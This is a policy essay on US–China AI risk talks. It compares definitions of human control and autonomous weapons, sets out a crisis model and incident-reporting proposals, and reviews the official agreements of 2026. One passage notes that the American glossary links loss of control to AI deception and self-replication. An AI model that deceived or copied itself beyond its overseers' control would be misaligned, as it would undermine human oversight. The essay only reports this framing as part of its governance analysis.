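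The same use of a weapon can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. If a well-informed commander sends a drone into an area that contains only enemy tanks, and the drone chooses which to hit, that could meet the American definition, but it fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms each strike. If an operator approves every strike on a screen without enough information to question the machine, that could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful human control and allow different weapons.

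The gap is wider for autonomous weapons. The American experts count as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Chinese glossary repeats Beijing's narrower description of "unacceptable" weapons, which are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people predict. A weapon that its operators can switch off does not fit that description, so a ban based on it would cover very few weapons.

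Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the aim was to understand why the definitions differ. The glossaries serve that aim, but a treaty would need a single definition.

### The joint paper on military AI

Four participants went further in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper that appeared after the US AI Action Plan of July 2025. Sisson set out a model of an AI crisis, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao replied to it.

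Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. Initiation is the cause. It may be a technical failure, such as an error in the model or a signal distorted by natural causes, or a government's use of an AI system to disrupt or destroy something, whether deliberately or not. Action is what the AI system then does. Effect is the harm to people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment. Response is what the injured country does next, which may start another crisis if it uses AI systems of its own.

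In an invented example, glare from the sea confuses the camera of an unarmed Chinese survey boat that steers itself (initiation). The boat turns across the path of an American supply ship (action), and the collision kills two civilian sailors (effect). The Americans send autonomous drones to surround the boat, and one jams its radio link (response). Washington saw the boat turn but doesn't know about the glare, so it cannot tell whether the cause was a fault or an attack. Beijing sees only that American drones have cut off its boat.

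Governments cannot regulate every possible cause, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. The first is by risk, which she defines as probability multiplied by seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. If a hypothetical failure would kill 1,000 people and had a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected toll would be between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year, too wide a range for a useful ranking. The second is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis, but that misses the scenarios nobody foresees. The third is to start with the systems closest to deployment, though governments would have to keep revising their forecasts.

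Sisson sees no reason to expect one method to work better than another. This makes agreement harder, because each government could prefer whichever method puts the other's weapons at the top of the list.

Kahl thinks verification is the deeper problem. Arms control is difficult when inspectors cannot tell military technology from civilian technology, and this is a problem with AI because software with military uses, such as hacking tools, can sit on both civilian and military networks. Even among military equipment, a drone that runs AI may look exactly like one that does not. An inspector would have to examine the software, but neither military wants to show its rival where its systems are vulnerable.

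He therefore proposes mostly confidence-building measures:

- a common classification of AI failures and incidents;
- exchanges about how each military tests its AI, without sharing code;
- advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems;
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI system causes unintended effects;
- protection of official channels against faked messages;
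- a pledge that a person will authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters;
- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications.

In the hypothetical collision, a standard procedure would give Beijing a quick way to report the fault. The pledge on human authorization would help less, because it covers only weapons and a government might not count jamming as a weapon. Outsiders also could not check whether a person had authorized a shot.

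Sun Chenghao would combine the ranking methods, giving priority to systems near deployment while watching for immature ones that advance suddenly. He also wants the level of human control to vary by task. For nuclear command and lethal targeting, a person should approve each action, or at least supervise and be able to intervene. Some surveillance and supply systems could eventually run without constant human control. The survey boat shows a weakness in that division, since an unarmed system can still kill people.

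Sun's best argument is that human control in many systems has shrunk to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. This criticism also applies to the Chinese glossary's definition, which requires confirmation but not understanding.

Xiao Qian focuses more on politics than on the model. She describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and she calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Her examples are mostly American policies, including export controls and the goal of winning the AI race, and she does not discuss the Chinese military's AI programs. The American participants expect less from trust. Edelman told Hass on Brookings' podcast in 2026 that the dialogue rests on a foundation "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

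The Cold War partly supports Edelman's argument, because Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals while distrusting each other. But they could count missiles and bombers. If Kahl is right that inspectors cannot do the same with AI, trust matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, and Xiao's argument is stronger than the Cold War comparison suggests.

### The CISS volume of June 2026

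By 2026 the agenda had widened from weapons to include AI that escapes human control and the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. At the twelfth round the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). CISS (2026) reported that at the fourteenth they discussed "loss of control", biological security and AI's effect on nuclear risk. The teams' starting points differed here too. The American glossary connects loss of control with specific traits of an AI system, such as deception and self-replication. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition in Chinese writing, where the phrase usually means just the absence of control.

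The June volume contains essays by five members of the Chinese team, all of whom were on the 2024 list. It is not a joint text, and its proposals do not commit the Americans.

Lu Chuanying's essay supports Kyle Chan's claim that Beijing is not racing for AGI. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept and that the state treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy, while the United States concentrates on the most capable models. At the 2025 webinar, Hass observed that the Chinese participants were more skeptical about AGI than the Americans. Dong Ting attributed this partly to the pressure on Chinese startups to make money quickly, and Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about AGI among themselves.

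On nuclear weapons, Sun proposes that China and the United States ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and would instead divide the path to a launch into steps and identify the risks at each.

Qi Haotian explains that a promise about the final decision is not enough because militaries are embedding AI at many points in the systems that detect threats and advise leaders. A president could make the decision personally and still rely on a machine's mistake. Qi also disagrees with Xiao's diagnosis. He considers the competition worse than a security dilemma because both countries want to use AI to gain an advantage, not only to protect what they have. If he is right, reassurance alone will not end the competition.

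Qi's most practical proposal is a narrow crisis channel for checking whether an AI anomaly is real, faked or spreading. Each side would quickly report when the incident happened, which systems were affected, how confident it was about the cause, any signs of deception, and what it had done to contain the problem. The two governments would leave blame for later. After the invented collision, Washington could have learned about the camera fault through such a channel before the drones arrived.

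Dong wants governments to take similar time over faked videos, which can provoke a diplomatic protest before anyone has verified them. She proposes that the governments consult for a few hours before responding, and that they make their technical labels for AI-generated content readable across borders. She writes that disinformation has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries, but the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue gave it one of three sessions in Venice in October 2024, according to CISS (2024). The participants concluded only that governments should take "practical measures".

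## Whether the dialogue influences governments

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue hope that officials will use their ideas. Washington and Beijing have held official talks on AI since 2024, so the governments' actions can be compared with what the experts had proposed.

### Official talks under Biden

At their San Francisco summit in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* called that meeting the first official dialogue between the two countries on the subject.

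The meeting went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), blames the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast in July 2026. He said a lack of diplomatic preparation had left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve.

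In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats that statement as a result of the Geneva meeting. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

### The agreements of 2026

President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, addressed the subject at a briefing on May 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had prepared the visit, described a narrow purpose for the talks, keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. He expected the talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

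The first session took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry announced the session on September 24, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was on a state visit to Washington at the time.

After the visit, the governments said they would set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. According to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications. US officials had announced the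 incident channel before the leaders met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technology (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence". This is a small example of the problem that led the Brookings and CISS teams to write glossaries. Beijing did welcome the talks, calling them an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

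Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides would use the incident channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Trump's enthusiasm has limits. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

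### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements.

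The narrow version would not cover a drone that finds and destroys a single tank, because that is hardly a major military operation. The broad version would cover it, but a government could argue that the person who launched the drone was "involved".

Beijing's account confirms neither version. The Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military AI. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in a July conference speech addressed to all countries, quoted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The phrase therefore reflects a standing Chinese position and is weak evidence of a new promise to Washington. Bessent may have described the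 conversation accurately, but the evidence for an understanding is his word. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is also unclear whether the November round took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, still described it as set for that month, and neither government appears to have announced that it did take place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there instead. Brookings scheduled an online event about the dialogue and the incident channel, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for November 23, but does not appear to have published any conclusions from it.

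### The case for unofficial talks

R. David Edelman's main argument for Track II is that officials have too little time. He told Hass that people in government cannot sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, so they depend on outside experts to work out the options. He compared Track II to a UN expert group on cybersecurity he had taken part in. The experts try to reach common understandings, and governments can then adopt some or none of them. Edelman thinks unofficial talks may produce better ideas than official ones, but he does not think they can claim better access.

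Hass added that progress over seven years had been "very jagged", with sudden advances following meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Both men argue for talks on the basis of mutual interest rather than trust.

This defense is hard to test. Governments that value deniability will rarely say where they found an idea, so a dialogue that changed policy might look much like one that did not. Hass's description of progress has a similar weakness, because any fruitless meeting could turn out to be the one before an advance.

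Xiao Qian of CISS thinks the main obstacles are political. Experts already discuss many of the technical problems, she argues, but sanctions and the habit of treating every AI development as part of a strategic rivalry make it harder to work on safety. She asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session, and wants researchers to be able to meet without risking their future travel. She also faults Beijing, which by September had published no clear agenda for the talks and had left Washington to shape much of it.

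On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers, which Xiao had advised against. Trump and Xi still met three days later, so new restrictions evidently do not stop the leaders from talking. They could still make it harder for technical staff to cooperate, which is Xiao's real concern. The silence about the November round is consistent with that, but there are many other possible reasons for it. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls separate from safety talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favors tighter controls and says that even escalating them would not rule out cooperation on safety.

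### The critics

Most of the published criticism concerns official talks or Chinese AI diplomacy in general, but much of it applies to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue too.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that governments can treat AI as an arms-control problem. At a Brookings event in October 2026, he said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). On that view, a principle will not bind either government if nobody can check compliance with it.

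Defenders of the talks reply that principles can be useful without being binding. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own benefit and the two compare methods. Neither has to inspect the other, because neither is acting in return for a concession. This argument is strong for safety testing, where a lab gains from learning a better method, but weak for weapons, because comparing methods will not stop a government that sees a military advantage in cutting corners. Lewis himself thinks standards and guidelines are a realistic subject for talks, so his position is close to Sheehan's.

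Chinese experts may also be speaking for their government rather than themselves. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe two Chinese scientists who promoted China's record on AI safety by video at a Capitol Hill panel in April. Both were active in Beijing's governance work. CISS's ties to the government raise the same doubt.

Participants in Track II tend to see such connections as useful, because an expert whom officials ignore cannot pass anything on to them. A former senior US official in another series of talks told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting was surely there to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because a written report would get the American message to Beijing faster. If so, the Chinese participants are better understood as a channel to their government than as independent critics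 of it. They do have some freedom, as Xiao's complaint about Beijing's missing agenda shows, though the complaint was mild.

Critics also question whether both countries benefit equally. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property and that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Beijing gains diplomatically even where its engagement has been "more performative than substantive".

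The risk of theft depends on what the two sides exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and Kyle Chan would share only limited information about misuse. Even sharing that carries some risk, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. As for Beijing's diplomatic gains, Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in international forums on AI, because staying away would leave China to write the rules. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were open to official talks, although Kim wanted to see the details first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called skepticism about such talks appropriate but thought Trump was right to raise AI in Beijing, since people can misuse a dangerous model wherever it was built.

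### The nuclear statement as a test

The strongest case that the dialogue influenced governments concerns human control of nuclear weapons. Hass and Colin Kahl published this principle among the two teams' shared views in April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi endorsed it. Another Brookings paper, *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, had recommended it as an early goal for official talks, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

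But the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Kahl was its policy chief when the review came out. So the idea more likely passed from the US government to the dialogue than the other way around.

Any influence would therefore have been on Beijing, since the new element in November 2024 was that Xi affirmed the principle alongside an American president. The dialogue might have helped by showing Chinese officials that their own experts could accept the wording. MacCarthy and Schonander's account suggests it did little more, because each government already favored the restraint for its own reasons and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The official meeting in Geneva is another possible explanation, though it went so badly that it seems an unlikely source of agreement.

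Three kinds of evidence would make a stronger case:

- a Chinese official saying that a ministry changed its position after reading the dialogue's summaries;
- a draft showing that the teams' wording had passed into an official text;
- a government accepting something it had earlier refused.

An unusual idea would also be easier to trace than a common one. If reports through the new channel had to include the same five details as Qi Haotian's proposed incident reports, the match would probably not be a coincidence.

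No official of either government appears to have provided evidence on the record that the dialogue influences governments. The closest evidence comes from an anonymous former official who took part in unofficial talks in Thailand in May 2024. The former official told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the 2023 summit without Track II dialogues, because the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. The American team also met Pentagon officials before the Thailand session and planned to report back afterward.

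This testimony is believable evidence that unofficial talks can help put a subject on the agenda, but it comes from someone with a stake in them. It also probably concerns a different series. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019, while the former official said AI entered the other talks around 2018. The first Brookings round after February 2024 was also in Bali, not Thailand.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. This is a commentator's judgment, not an official's, and if Hass is right about Geneva, the preparation did little good. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the dialogue the most durable channel of its kind. Its survival shows that its hosts and funders value it, but not whether officials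 do.

### Brookings' proposals and what the governments agreed

Shortly before the Beijing summit, Hass interviewed Chan in writing about what the two governments should do. The interview, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, contains three proposals that can be compared with the official record.

| Chan's proposal, May 2026 | Publicly known by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonbinding safety guidelines for advanced models, including safeguards against help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks | No common guidelines. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. |
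| Sharing limited information about attempted misuse, such as prompts, patterns of behavior and types of attacker | A dialogue about risks and benefits, with no announced exchange of misuse data |
| Formal and informal emergency channels for AI incidents | An official incident channel, with no published rules for using it |

Chan wanted common guidelines to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. Another Brookings paper from 2026, *AI risks from non-state actors*, made a similar proposal. The governments have not adopted such guidelines.

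The incident channel is the closest match, but it is weak evidence of influence because many people had asked for one, including Xiao and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University around the time of the Beijing summit. The overlap in subject matter is even weaker evidence. Hass notes in the introduction to the interview that Treasury officials had already signaled that the leaders would discuss threats from non-state actors, so Brookings was responding to the government's agenda on that topic.

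Chan expected neither government to accept binding limits on military AI, though he thought Xi might want official talks on the subject. The Shenzhen understanding fits that forecast, since Bessent described it as a principle and nobody has published any means of enforcing it.

In a Brookings publication, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended regular exchanges between technical experts, separate from other bargaining. The governments instead made the first session part of a trade negotiation, led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier. One advantage of this arrangement is that senior leaders are paying attention. Chan said at the October event that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", even if the talks began modestly. The risk is that a quarrel over tariffs could hold up work on safety.

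Sheehan hoped the November round would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and give the governments a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, was more demanding. It called for the two sides to define what counts as a major risk and to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific issues in November.

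Much of this list resembles the dialogue's work, such as Kahl's proposed classification of AI failures. Yuyuan Tantian had also interviewed a core participant in US–China Track II talks, but did not name the series. Ideas from unofficial talks may therefore be reaching the debate in China, but the list comes from a commentator, and neither government has published an agenda that includes it.
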